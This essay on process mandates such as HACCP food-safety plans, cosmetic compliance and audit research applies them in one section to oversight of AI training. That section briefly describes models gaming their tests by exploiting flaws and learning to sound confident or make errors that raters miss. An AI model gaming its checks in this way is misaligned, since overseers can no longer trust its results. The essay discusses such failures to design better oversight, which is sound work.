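# What keeps legally required safety processes from becoming paperwork, and what this means for oversight of AI training

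## What is a process mandate, and when is compliance with it cosmetic?

A process mandate is a legal requirement to carry out a safety procedure, such as planning, review or documentation, without prescribing the technology or the result. Governments have imposed them on mines, railways, chemical plants and food processors. One of the most widespread is HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), a system for controlling hazards in food as a firm handles it. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) issued rules in 1996 requiring meat and poultry processors to use HACCP, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for seafood and juice. The European Union, Canada, Australia and Japan introduced regulations after international guidelines appeared in 2003, according to Penn State Extension's *Understanding FSMA HACCP HARPC and the Preventive Controls for Human Food Rule*.

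American meat inspectors had long relied on sight and smell, a routine nicknamed "poke and sniff" that cannot detect microbes. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe HACCP as the regulators' response to that weakness. Because the inspector can't see the hazard, the firm has to work out where it could arise and control it there.

### How a HACCP plan works

The usual description of the method is *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), by NACMCF, a committee that advises US food agencies on microbes. The guidelines' running example is a plant that makes frozen cooked beef patties.

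A team from the plant first lists the hazards, meaning anything biological, chemical or physical that is reasonably likely to make someone ill if uncontrolled. Raw beef can carry *Salmonella* and toxin-producing strains of *E. coli*, and undercooked ground beef has caused outbreaks, so the team lists both bacteria. It then identifies critical control points, the steps where control is essential to remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Cooking is the control point for these bacteria. Each control point needs a critical limit, a value that separates safe from unsafe operation. In the example, the patties need heat equivalent to 155°F (about 68°C) for 16 seconds, and two plants can meet this requirement in different ways. One sets limits on oven temperature and humidity, belt speed, and the thickness and composition of the patty. The other measures the temperature inside patties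 as they leave the oven.

Workers monitor these limits, continuously if the instruments allow it, and sign the readings. When a reading misses the limit, the plant has to find and correct the cause, decide what happens to the affected patties, and record what it did. Another step, verification, checks whether staff follow the plan and whether the plan would control the hazard if they did, neither of which a temperature log can establish. For patties, the second check requires scientific grounds for the time and temperature, plus studies confirming that the oven delivers them to every patty. Record-keeping completes the committee's seven principles. US meat processors do not need advance approval for the plan, but inspectors may read it, review the records, watch the line and take their own samples.

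Plants seldom monitor a control point by testing the food for microbes, because laboratory results take too long and reliably detecting low levels of contamination requires more samples than a plant can usually take. NACMCF warns that an inadequate sampling scheme may give a plant a false sense of security. Dairies likewise measure how hot the milk got and for how long, rather than testing each batch for surviving bacteria. Microbial tests do help check that the system as a whole works.

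### Three places to intervene

Coglianese and Lazer sort regulation by the stage at which government intervenes in a firm's activity. A firm plans, then acts, and its actions produce outputs, including harms to other people.

A technology standard intervenes at the acting stage by prescribing the equipment or method, such as the oven and cooking time for patties. A performance standard intervenes at the output stage by setting a result, such as a maximum level of *Salmonella* in finished patties, and leaves the means to the firm. HACCP intervenes at the planning stage, an approach Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. Firms must analyse their own risks, write a plan and usually follow it, though some laws require only the plan. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but does not require them to do it. Regulators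 also combine these types. The USDA added limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to its HACCP rules.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that a government could choose any of these types if research, monitoring and enforcement cost nothing. Because they do cost something, the choice should depend on how expensive it is to measure results and how much the firms resemble one another, both at a given moment and over time.

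| | Results cheap to measure | Results costly to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms alike, technology stable** | Technology or performance standard | Technology standard |
| **Firms varied, or technology changing** | Performance standard | Process mandate |

A process mandate belongs in the bottom right-hand cell because firms there differ widely and their results are costly to measure. A single prescribed method will be wasteful for some firms and inadequate for others, and a target is hard to enforce. Each firm, however, knows its own machines, staff and ingredients, and can foresee failures that an outsider would miss. It lacks a sufficient motive to look for them or to tell the government what it finds. A process mandate is meant to supply that motive while leaving the analysis to the firm. Food production fits this description well. Even within fruit juice, a narrow trade, the FDA observed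 that "no two processors use the same source of incoming materials". Chemical safety fits too, since one federal rule alone covered more than 25,000 facilities of very different kinds.

Coglianese and Lazer present this as a general guide, other things being equal, and acknowledge that required planning might sometimes work better than a technology standard even among similar firms. But a legislature that follows the guide will choose process mandates in the fields where it is hardest to see whether they work. The regulator cannot easily judge a firm by its results, and cannot compare its plan with a template because different firms need different plans, so it is left to judge the firm by its documents. Coglianese and Lazer concede in their conclusion that the conditions that rule out the other kinds of regulation may also make it harder for government to determine what counts as "good management".

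How bad this is depends on the field. *Salmonella* results that arrive too late to stop a shipment can still be good enough for judging a law, because thousands of them can show whether contamination in an industry is going up or down. There is much less evidence for judging a law on chemical safety, because major accidents are rare and no laboratory test exists for the safe handling of chemicals.

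### Three ways for a procedure to be empty

Cosmetic compliance means meeting the visible requirements of a rule without changing the conduct the rule was meant to change. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) applied the phrase to corporate codes of conduct and internal compliance programmes. These differ somewhat from HACCP because American law often rewards them without requiring them. A firm that can show it had an "effective" programme faces less liability, or none, when its employees break the law. Krawiec argues that the outward signs of an effective programme are easy to copy, while courts and regulators have difficulty telling whether it works, particularly after the event. A firm that profits from illegal conduct can therefore pay for a programme and continue as before. Krawiec grants that most managers are probably sincere, but even a firm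 with a sound culture and few formal procedures has to add costly ones in case something goes wrong and a court asks to see them.

Research on organisations uses a broader term, decoupling, for a gap between an organisation's formal procedures and its practice, or between its practice and the goal the practice should serve. When applying the term to a required safety procedure, it helps to separate three situations whose records look much alike.

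Sometimes nobody follows the procedure. The patty plant's plan calls for regular temperature readings, and a worker fills in the whole column at the end of the shift. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) calls this policy–practice decoupling. It need not involve deceit. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) drew a random sample of 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area and asked their leaders about strategic plans, which funders often require. Eighty leaders discussed a plan in enough detail to analyse, and in 24 of those charities the plan did not change daily work. Some leaders could not find the document or compared it to a doorstop, but the head of a support group had planned in earnest and then found that the group could not afford to hire the people the plan called for.

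An organisation can also follow a procedure exactly as written without changing any decision. Suppose the patty plant's team meets every year, goes through the hazard analysis and signs it, but never considers a different belt speed. At one of the charities, a youth centre, the director updated the plan about once a year because "it's what other people want", and added that it did not change much. Bromley and colleagues count this as symbolic adoption, along with the plans that nobody could find. Regulators have reason to distinguish procedures that change nothing from faked records. An inspector who compares the temperature log with the oven's own instruments has a fair chance of catching invented readings, but will find nothing wrong with the annual review, because the meeting took place and the minutes are accurate.

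People can also follow a procedure sincerely, and change their work because of it, without achieving its goal. NACMCF warns that if the team misses a hazard that needed control, the plan will fail "regardless of how well it is followed". The patty plant might run its oven flawlessly while bacteria get onto the cooked patties at the packing table. Bromley and Powell call this gap between procedure and goal means–ends decoupling, and consider it more common today and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice. It also creates problems within organisations. Those that try to monitor work with unclear effects grow more complicated internally, reform themselves perpetually, and often divert resources from their main purpose.

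The charity interviews are limited evidence on this last kind of gap, because they covered what leaders reported about their routines and nobody measured whether clients were better off. The researchers use the label "symbolic implementation" for the 49 of 80 charities where planning had become part of regular work, but this does not mean that planning failed in all 49.

A firm that sincerely follows a misguided procedure is not complying cosmetically, because it has changed its conduct. The distinction makes no difference to the person who eats the patty, but it should matter to a regulator, because fixing one failure can make the other worse. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, makes this argument about voluntary environmental and labour standards, in settings where outsiders struggle to observe practices, trace causes and measure results. To stop firms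 from adopting a standard in name only, its makers write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them. But uniform rules suit varied and complicated problems badly, and they discourage firms from using their own judgement, so firms may comply more fully while getting further from the goal. Wijen's argument is conceptual and doesn't include an estimate of the size of the effect. Still, the settings it covers are close to the bottom right-hand cell of the table, where Coglianese and Lazer would put process mandates.

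### A working test

One question deals with all three situations: would any decision or result have differed without the process?

Decisions are the easier half to check. A plant with a working HACCP system should be able to point to a batch it held back, a belt it slowed, or an oven it replaced because of the system. If several years of records show no such decision, it is reasonable to suspect that compliance is cosmetic, but there are innocent explanations. The plant may have been safe before the law took effect, or the procedure may guard against something rare. An alarm on an oven that has never failed has not changed any decisions, but it would if the oven failed. The test therefore has to include what the process would do with a bad case, as well as what it has done with the cases that came up.

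Results are harder to assess, because they must be compared with what would have happened without the process. Coglianese and Lazer caution that comparing figures from before and after a rule does not control for other causes. Decisions can raise the same problem. In Massachusetts, about 80 per cent of surveyed facilities reported making at least some of the toxic chemical reductions identified in their required planning, although the law left them free to ignore the plan. That is encouraging, but it is unclear from the survey how many of those projects the firms would have found and carried out anyway.

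### Oversight of AI training

Oversight of training consists of the people, AI systems and procedures that judge a model's behaviour while a developer trains it, and so shape what it learns. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further by scoring what it does and adjusting it towards behaviour that scores well. Some scores come from people, who compare two answers and mark the better one. Developers often train a separate model to predict those choices so that it can score many more answers than people could read. Other scores come from AI-generated feedback, where another model judges answers against written instructions. Developers can also monitor training as it runs, with staff or automated systems checking samples of the model's work for warning signs, such as a program that passes its tests by exploiting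 a flaw in them. The model learns from any errors in these judgements. If raters prefer confident answers to correct ones, for example, it learns to sound confident. The risk grows as models take on work that raters cannot easily check, such as a long proof or a large piece of software. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on such work, for instance by having a second model search for mistakes and explain them to a human judge.

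A law requiring such oversight might look much like HACCP. It could oblige a developer to list how training might teach a model dangerous or deceptive behaviour, and to state when checks for that behaviour take place, who or what performs them, and with what qualifications. It could require people to re-examine a share of the judgements that AI systems make, set a level of disagreement at which training must pause, and demand records of each pause and what followed. It might also require an outside reviewer. Such a law would leave the choice of training method to the developer. There is a case for this because, although the leading developers are few, their methods change quickly and no one has a cheap and accepted measure of the harm that good oversight prevents. Under the table's criteria, these conditions point towards a process mandate.

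It also exposes the law to every kind of empty compliance found in the patty plant. Raters might click through comparisons without reading them. Monitors might file accurate reports on a worrying pattern while the training run continues unchanged. Or careful, well-paid raters might approve answers with errors too subtle for them to notice, and their diligent oversight would then teach the model to make more such errors.

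Four conditions could plausibly keep a process mandate meaningful. First, the process could be tied to measured outcomes, so that someone counts the harm in question, or a close proxy for it, and compares the count with what the plan promised. Second, the regulator could employ people skilled enough to judge whether a plan is good, not just whether it exists. Third, the work could undergo adversarial review by someone with the task and incentive to find flaws. Fourth, failure could have consequences that a firm would pay to avoid. Each condition may not help on its own. For example, if a regulator can only read documents, heavy penalties give a firm a strong incentive to perfect its documents.

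## Why do required safety processes turn into paperwork?

A firm that writes a safety plan and leaves it in a drawer may simply have added up its costs. Coglianese and Lazer set out the sum in a model with two stages. The firm first chooses whether to plan. If it plans, it learns what the plan would cost to carry out, and then chooses whether to act. Four quantities decide the outcome:

- P1 is the expected penalty for not planning.
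- P2 is the expected penalty for planning but not acting.
- Cp is the cost of planning.
- M is the firm's payoff from acting, meaning what it gains minus what it spends. M is negative when a safety measure costs the firm more than it brings in, however much good it does other people.

A firm that skips the plan has an expected loss of P1, the penalty for not planning multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A firm that plans but shelves the plan loses Cp + P2, where Cp is the cost of planning and P2 is the expected penalty for not acting on the plan. A firm that plans and acts loses Cp − M, where M is its net gain from acting.

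Coglianese and Lazer mostly use symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative, in hundreds of thousands of dollars. Suppose a plant would spend 1 to write a plan (Cp = 1) and lose 10 by carrying it out (M = −10). The penalty is 5 for having no plan (P1) and 3 for not carrying one out (P2). Skipping the plan costs the plant 5, writing it and carrying it out costs 11, and writing it and shelving it costs 4. Managers who mean no harm and only want to keep costs down will therefore write the plan and shelve it.

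The obvious response is a heavier penalty, but a great deal depends on which one.

| Expected penalties | Skip the plan | Plan and shelve | Plan and act | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 = 5, P2 = 3 | 5 | 4 | 11 | Shelve |
| P1 = 20, P2 = 3 | 20 | 4 | 11 | Shelve |
| P1 = 5, P2 = 12 | 5 | 13 | 11 | Skip |
| P1 = 12, P2 = 12 | 12 | 13 | 11 | Act |

The plant already has a plan, so quadrupling the penalty for having none changes nothing. If the penalty for leaving the plan unused quadruples instead, the plant stops planning altogether, which is slightly worse.

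The thresholds come from working through the two decisions in reverse order. Once the plan exists, the plant has already spent Cp, and it compares a loss of −M from acting with a loss of P2 from doing nothing. It acts only if P2 is greater than −M, which here is 10. At the outset, it will plan with the intention of acting only if P1, the loss from having no plan, is greater than Cp − M, or 11. The law therefore leads to action only if both conditions are met. If P2 is too low, the plant will pay for a plan and ignore it whenever P1 exceeds Cp + P2.

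These are expected penalties, and inspectors don't catch everyone. If they discover one shelved plan in ten, an expected penalty of 10 requires a fine of 100. A 10 per cent chance of detection multiplies the necessary fine by ten, and a 1 per cent chance multiplies it by a hundred, by which point it may exceed anything a court would impose or the firm could pay. (The arithmetic assumes a firm that weighs risks by their average cost. A nervous firm will need less persuading.)

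Inspectors can also detect a missing plan more easily than a neglected one. They only have to ask for a plan to learn that it is missing, but somebody has to compare it with what happens on the factory floor to learn that it is neglected. Suppose the law sets the same fine of 12 for both offences, and inspectors detect every missing plan but only one neglected plan in ten. P1 is then 12 and P2 is 1.2, so skipping the plan costs 12, acting on it costs 11, and writing it and then shelving it costs 2.2. Paperwork is by far the cheapest option, even though the fines are equal.

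In the early years of HACCP for seafood, inspectors had little chance of seeing neglect. The FDA visited each fish processor about once a year and looked at a single product line. Coglianese and Lazer report that in about half of these visits the chosen line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. An occasional visit can show whether a firm has a cold store, but not whether it cleans its work surfaces every day, because the firm may clean them only while the inspector is present.

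### When does acting pay?

The example depends on M being −10, but M isn't always negative, because some safety measures save money. A firm doesn't know M until it has planned. Until then it has only an expectation, E(M), and it will plan without being required to if E(M) exceeds Cp. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm that sees a 10 per cent chance of discovering a process worth $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing worth doing. E(M) is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that.

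Comparing what the firm expects beforehand with what it finds out afterwards gives four scenarios.

| Scenario | Does planning look worthwhile beforehand? | Does acting pay once the plan exists? | What the law has to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| B | No | Yes | Planning |
| C | Yes | No | Acting |
| D | No | No | Planning and acting |

In scenario A, a voluntary scheme is enough. Coglianese and Lazer place the European Union's eco-management programme in this scenario because firms joined it hoping that looking for pollution would also reveal waste. They add that some firms may join for the publicity and keep polluting.

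Planning laws look best in Scenario B. The firm would never have looked for reductions on its own but is glad it did, so P2 can be zero. Massachusetts wrote its toxic chemicals law on this theory, and its environmental agency describes the planning as a search for reductions that "make economic sense" for the facility. The high share of Massachusetts facilities that reported carrying out at least some of their projects fits the theory. But "at least some" could mean only a few, and one would expect facilities to start with the projects that paid for themselves.

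In Scenario C, a firm plans because it hopes to save money, but finds a measure that would benefit the public at the firm's expense. In Scenario D, which Coglianese and Lazer consider likely the most common, the firm has too little reason to look for such measures or to act on them. For example, contaminated food is hard to trace to one plant, so a processor that makes people ill avoids much of the cost. The illustrative plant with M = −10 is also in Scenario D. If a legislature mistakes D for B and passes a law that requires planning, firms will write plans but still have too little reason to act on them.

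The model assumes that firms decide by calculation, which is only partly true. Coglianese and Lazer mention an alternative in which managers settle for what is good enough, and a planning requirement works by drawing their attention to something they had never considered. Such a firm might act on a plan that a calculating firm would shelve. The model also has no data behind it, so although it explains why shelving a plan can be sensible, it doesn't show how many firms do so.

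### Leaving the hazard out

A shelved plan still records the hazard, so anyone who reads it can ask what the firm did next. A firm can avoid that question by never putting the hazard in writing.

If the illustrative plant has two hazards, one that would cost 10 to fix and one that would cost 1, an honest plan covers both and costs 12 to write and carry out. A plan that mentions only the cheaper one to fix costs 2. This costs the plant less than shelving an honest plan, and the plant doesn't risk P2, the penalty for ignoring a plan, because it does everything the plan calls for. Raising P2 to 100 would leave the cost at 2 unless somebody noticed the omission. A heavier penalty for ignoring a plan therefore gives the plant more reason to keep the plan short.

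Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms gain little by recording a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find on their own, particularly if it has no cheap fix. This is a fundamental problem with letting firms write their own safety plans, because the knowledge that qualifies them to do so also helps them judge which hazards they can omit without being caught.

A law that forces firms to act on what they find can also discourage them from looking. The firm in the earlier example had a 10 per cent chance of finding a process worth $1 million. Suppose it also has a 10 per cent chance of finding a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator would force it to carry out at a cost of $2 million. E(M) then drops from $100,000 to −$100,000, so a firm that would have planned if left alone now prefers not to. Coglianese and Lazer therefore conclude that a penalty for inaction must be paired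 with some planning requirement, even in scenario C, where the firm was going to plan anyway.

An internal environmental audit could serve as evidence against the firm that carried it out, which gave firms a reason to be less candid. To encourage candour, American authorities have tried to assure firms that they will generally not use audits that way, even though this means giving up some of the penalty for what the audits reveal.

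Omitted hazards are hard to count, so the argument here rests on incentives. Some incentives, however, discourage omission. A food company known for making people ill won't stay in business long, and its competitors have an interest in protecting the trade's reputation. How much these pressures help depends on whether anyone can trace the illness to the company.

### Why courts and regulators accept the paper

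American law on corporate crime lets penalties depend partly on what a firm has set up on paper, whereas the model assumes they depend on what the firm did. Under the federal Organizational Sentencing Guidelines of 1991, a judge multiplies a base fine by a figure between 0.05 and 4, depending on how blameworthy the organisation was. According to Krawiec, an "effective" compliance programme can reduce the fine by up to 60 per cent if nothing else counts against the firm.

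The commission that wrote the guidelines had considered an early proposal, much closer to the model, that would have based the fine on the harm the offence did and the probability of detecting it. The commission found this unworkable, partly because nobody could quantify all the harm or had reliable data on how often offences are detected. The early drafts gave no credit for compliance programmes, and business groups lobbied hard for it. Judges therefore came to assess these programmes in a field where results are hard to measure, much as inspectors assess plans under a process mandate.

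Assessing a programme isn't easy either. A case reaches sentencing because somebody in the firm broke the law, but the guidelines tell judges that failing to prevent the offence does not by itself prove the programme ineffective. That is reasonable, since no programme stops every offence in a large company, but it leaves judges checking for a list of features: a written code, training, monitoring, a way to report violations without reprisal, and a senior person in charge. Any firm with money can acquire these, so judges end up rewarding firms for having them, Krawiec argues.

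The clearest cases come from harassment law. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence when a supervisor harasses an employee without the employer's knowledge. The employer has to show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its remedies. Some lower courts came close to treating a written policy as enough on its own, though the Supreme Court never held that it was. One ruled for an employer that had a policy, a two-hour training session and a complaint procedure that the employee had not used. In a case against the supermarket chain Publix, the employee had complained informally to three managers, but the court declined to treat the company as knowing about the harassment because the complaints hadn't gone through the channels in its policy.

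Rulings like these prove that it happens, but Krawiec concedes that how often is an empirical question the article answers only in part, and notes many cases in which judges refused to accept an employer's policies as proof of good faith. The sentencing record is a bigger problem for the argument, because only two organisations received a lighter sentence for having an effective programme from 1994 to 2001. Krawiec argues that this is because most organisations that reach sentencing are small firms, which often can't afford a programme and whose senior managers were involved in the offence, while large companies settle or plead and use their programmes as a bargaining point. That may well be right, but it would mean that companies get the reward in negotiations, which are much harder for outsiders to observe.

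There is better evidence that companies believe in the reward. In a survey of ethics officers in 2000, 53 per cent said the guidelines had "a lot of influence" on their organisation's commitment to ethics. That belief is enough to explain why compliance programmes spread.

The courts' leniency matters because the programmes may not prevent offences. Krawiec could find only three large studies of the kind of programme the guidelines recommend, and none found that it deterred offences. In the most recent, McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers compared companies' programmes with their violations of workplace safety law. The recommended features were associated with *more* wilful and repeated violations. The researchers speculated that firms use the programmes to hide managers' involvement or to reduce liability for deliberate offences. But firms with bad records also have more reason to adopt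 a programme, and the correlation alone can't show which explanation is right. Three studies are also limited evidence, and they cover programmes that firms adopt in the hope of leniency, which may work differently from a hazard analysis required by law.

### How a firm's answer becomes the legal standard

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, argued that firms also shape the laws they respond to. American civil rights law forbids employers to discriminate but leaves largely unclear what they must do to comply. Employers answer with visible symbols of compliance, such as a policy, an equal-opportunity office or a grievance procedure. As these symbols spread, lawyers and personnel managers come to regard them as compliance itself, and eventually judges do too. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the content of the law comes partly from the organisations it is meant to govern. In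 an article with Mark Suchman, she complained that researchers who study organisations treated law as a clear command from outside, when it is really "obscure, fragmented and highly ambiguous".

Krawiec, who cites Edelman's work, describes a similar sequence in four phases. A legislature passes a law that is necessarily incomplete. Firms and their advisers fill in the gaps. One way of filling them becomes dominant, and then courts and agencies approve it. After that, a firm that does things differently is taking a risk, even if its way works better. Judges can approve a self-serving interpretation without being corrupt or beholden to industry, because they lack the time, money and expertise to tell it from a good one.

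The sentencing guidelines of 1991 closely resembled a model that American defence contractors had devised to fend off regulation. After a whistleblower exposed fraud, overbilling and kickbacks in the industry in the mid-1980s, fifty-five contractors agreed to adopt ethics codes and appoint ethics officers, which largely succeeded in keeping federal regulators away. Representatives of the group later testified about their model to the sentencing commission before it issued the guidelines. The Department of Health and Human Services then based its own criteria for effective compliance on the guidelines, so within about a decade and a half the contractors' arrangement had become a federal standard for others.

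Advisers profited from the guidelines, which some in the trade called "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991". Krawiec argues that lawyers, consultants and personnel managers have an interest in describing the law as more demanding than it is, because clients then need more of their services. Clients' interest in saving money limits this exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it, since a programme that costs too much is still cheaper than a large award of damages.

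Diversity training shows how the standard affects the work. Some trainers used to ask managers to talk openly about stereotypes. At the grocery chain Lucky Stores, managers gave examples when a consultant asked for them, and in 1992 a court admitted their remarks as evidence in a discrimination suit. Lawyers began to advise companies to hold "jury worthy" sessions, to keep prejudices and stereotypes out of the discussion, and to write the materials with a future lawsuit in mind. The evidence Krawiec reviews makes it doubtful that frank sessions ever reduced discrimination, but the lawyers would have given the same advice even if the sessions had worked.

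In this history, industry practice became a legal standard. The standard may still be a good one, since practices can also spread because they work. Susan Sturm, a legal scholar whom Krawiec criticises, studied anti-discrimination programmes at Deloitte & Touche, Intel and Home Depot, and concluded that each workplace needs its own remedy, which an open-ended law allows employers to find. Sturm accepts that judges may rubber-stamp procedures that don't work. Krawiec replies that they already have, and that three firms give little reason for optimism about the rest.

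Process mandates are exposed to the same drift because legislatures deliberately leave them open-ended. Massachusetts asks firms for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, and somebody has to decide what that means. Regulators often publish guidance to help. The FDA tells processors that its HACCP guidance isn't binding, but a processor that departs from it has to show scientifically that its own measures are adequate. Coglianese and Lazer see a risk that firms will treat such guidance as binding in practice. If they do, copying the model plan becomes the safe course, and the local knowledge that the law was meant to draw on goes unused.

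### Work arranged for the auditor

Michael Power, who teaches accounting at the London School of Economics, made a broader claim about all kinds of checking. His *The audit society* (1999) describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and public services. The government had handed tasks to separate bodies but still wanted control, and audits seemed to provide it. Auditors can't watch all the work, so they examine the organisation's own system for watching itself. To pass, the organisation needs targets, records and signatures that an auditor can examine, and people then rearrange the work to produce them.

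Power distinguished two ways this goes wrong. In decoupling, a compliance department prepares the records, the auditor reads them, and everybody else carries on as before. The plant with the shelved plan is an example. In colonisation, the audit changes the work itself, and people start to do whatever the auditor can count. A colonised organisation is harder to criticise because it isn't faking anything. Bromley and Powell's concept of means–ends decoupling overlaps a lot with colonisation.

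*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) describes what looks like a case of colonisation at an international development charity, which it calls TDO. The head office in Britain began to count "beneficiaries", the people each project had reached. The Asian office had been good at small, experimental projects suited to local conditions. It began repeating existing projects that would add a few thousand people to the total, and avoided campaigning work, whose beneficiaries are hard to count. The charity came to measure improvements in health by counting toilets. The number of toilets rose, but there was hardly any evidence that anyone was healthier. The director for Asia said that "in the books it's a success story" but that the staff considered it a failure.

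Power's thesis has been very popular, and Maltby (2007), in *There is no such thing as audit society*, thinks it has received too little criticism. Maltby criticises the 1994 article in which Power first set out the argument. Power declined to define auditing there because the idea of audit mattered more than what auditors do. Maltby replies that anything can then count as evidence, such as a personal trainer's "audit" of a client's muscles or a Scottish school project in which pupils audit their snacks. Power's history is also thin. Power derives all the newer audits from financial auditing and says that financial auditors promote the inspection of systems, but a page later says that the same auditors dislike the checklists used in such inspections because they get in the way of professional judgement.

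Maltby's most important objection to Power is that some people need audits to work. When an auditor misses a fraud, employees lose jobs and suppliers go unpaid, so they have reason to want better audits. Power describes a public that is only anxious and is comforted to know an audit has happened. Yet charities and trade unions regularly demand environmental and social audits, and companies regularly resist them, which would be strange if audits only ever gave approval. Maltby cites a 1997 audit by the accountants Ernst & Young, paid for by Nike, that disclosed lethal dangers to workers making the company's shoes in Vietnam. Rules also have uses beyond auditing. British product standards, for example, help buyers avoid appliances that could electrocute them.

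These objections seriously weaken the general thesis. Researchers have documented many times that organisations game their targets and lose sight of their goals. But the claim that Britain became a society which audits itself for comfort is an interpretation, and Maltby is right that Power left it hard to refute, because anyone who defends auditing looks like one more person fooled by it. The narrower claim that people reshape work so that an auditor can check it still holds, and anyone can observe this at TDO without a theory of society.

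In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) admits that the term "audit society" refers "imprecisely" to the growth of new kinds of accounting and performance measurement, and that the original argument never explained how the process works inside an organisation. Nor did it explain why these practices keep growing if they do so much harm and so many people say so. Power offers a theoretical model that explains this growth through the audit trail, the routine production of records that lead from the work to the report. In this model, people who produce such records year after year come to treat them as the facts about performance, even if they know how much the records leave out, and they set up similar records elsewhere.

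The same paper drops the idea that auditing inevitably corrupts what is audited. Recording a value can give it a standing in the organisation that it would otherwise lack. In an example Power borrows from the accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood, the cost of caring for a patient was a notion of health economists until accountants turned it into a figure that hospitals could act on. Similarly, the temperature log in a HACCP plant exists partly for the inspector, but the plant also uses it to find out that a batch of patties is undercooked. Power now describes a trade-off between the risks and benefits of keeping accounts of what an organisation values. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (Power, 2022), a self-critical look back after 25 years, Power adds that the thesis needs adjusting for digital technology, as the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance blur.

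For someone designing a process mandate, the revised view is more useful than the original complaint about auditing because it lets them ask, for each record, whether anyone who could change the work looks at it or only the person who checks the file.

### Do policymakers want the ritual?

Ramoglou and colleagues dispute an assumption shared by everyone discussed so far, that the people who write the rules want them to work. They argue that policymakers often promote a practice for appearances and expect organisations to understand this without being told. The same instruction to do well on some measure can come from a policymaker who believes in the measure, one who doesn't care what happens, one who doubts the measure but expects obedience anyway, or one who doubts it and hopes that people will comply only on paper.

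Their evidence again comes from TDO. The British director who had introduced the count of beneficiaries told the researchers that its only purpose was to give supporters a sense of the scale of the charity's work, and was frustrated to learn that some staff had come to think of it as "the most important thing". On this reading, the Asian office went wrong by believing what head office told it.

The "policymaker" in this small case is the head of a charity dealing with its own staff. They share an employer and can talk directly, whereas a legislature addresses thousands of firms it will never meet. The director was also explaining a policy after it had gone badly, when most people would be inclined to say they had never meant it so seriously. Ramoglou and colleagues also limit their argument to practices of measurement and audit that rest on exaggerated faith in numbers. They exempt commitments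 to protect people and the environment, which they think organisations should honour in earnest. A food safety plan is meant to protect people but involves a good deal of form-filling, so it is unclear whether their argument covers it.

Krawiec considers the same possibility for an actual statute. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made companies report on their internal controls and disclose whether they had a code of ethics for senior financial officers. If legislators thought the markets had fallen because investors had irrationally lost confidence, they may have regarded these provisions as a way to win investors back with as little disruption to business as possible. Krawiec raises this only in a footnote and is sceptical, because it requires investors to be rather naive. She also concedes there that some laws are so ill-advised that everyone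 is better off if nobody enforces them. But even when a law isn't enforced, firms spend a lot of money if they have to build compliance departments for it.

None of this shows that legislators commonly want safety laws to produce only paperwork, and their intentions are hard to infer from the penalties they choose. A legislature that wanted only documents would penalize firms for having no plan but not for ignoring the plan they had. Massachusetts did this with toxic chemicals, yet it appears to have sincerely hoped that firms would find savings. Legislators' later actions are better evidence of what they want. If they learn that firms are shelving their plans because acting on them isn't profitable, and still leave P2 at zero, they have at least come to accept paperwork as enough.

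## Do process mandates improve safety, and does it matter whether results can be measured?

Legislators can tell whether firms carry out the plans they are required to write only if somebody measures the results. For most process mandates, nobody has done this rigorously. The best evidence concerns toxic chemicals, because federal law has required large American factories since the late 1980s to report how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes these reports as the Toxics Release Inventory, which gives researchers yearly figures for thousands of plants in states with different laws.

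### Planning laws and toxic releases

In the 1990s, 14 states required factories to plan how they would prevent pollution and to file public reports on their progress. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 plants inside and outside those states, allowing for differences between plants, the other regulations they faced, and how much each state's residents cared about the environment. Plants that had to plan cut their releases by 30 per cent more than plants that didn't, according to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller), the final report of the Harvard project behind the study. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) puts the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes).

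That is a large effect for laws that prescribed neither a method nor a result. But *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) points out that the difference was gone once the laws had been in force for six years.

The gap may have closed because plants made the cheap improvements first and then had no reason to make expensive ones. The model in which planning reveals savings but nothing compels a firm to act predicts this. The National Academy of Sciences' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) leans towards this view, and warns that required planning becomes a paperwork exercise for at least some firms. But the gap would also close if plants in other states caught up by copying what the plants that had to plan had learned. In that case the laws did more good than the comparison shows, because they also helped plants they didn't cover.

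A study of a broader group of state programmes gives some support to the copying explanation. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed 6,486 factories from 1988 to 2003. The programmes offered technical advice, seminars, grants and awards, and some charged fees for filing reports or fined plants that failed to file. None legally required a plant to pollute less, and Bui and Kapon call them voluntary, so they are similar to process mandates but not the same. Releases were 11 to 15 per cent lower under these programmes. Plants also released less when more factories in their industry in other states had access to advice or seminars. This spillover was larger in states that started their programmes late, where those programmes had no detectable effect of their own.

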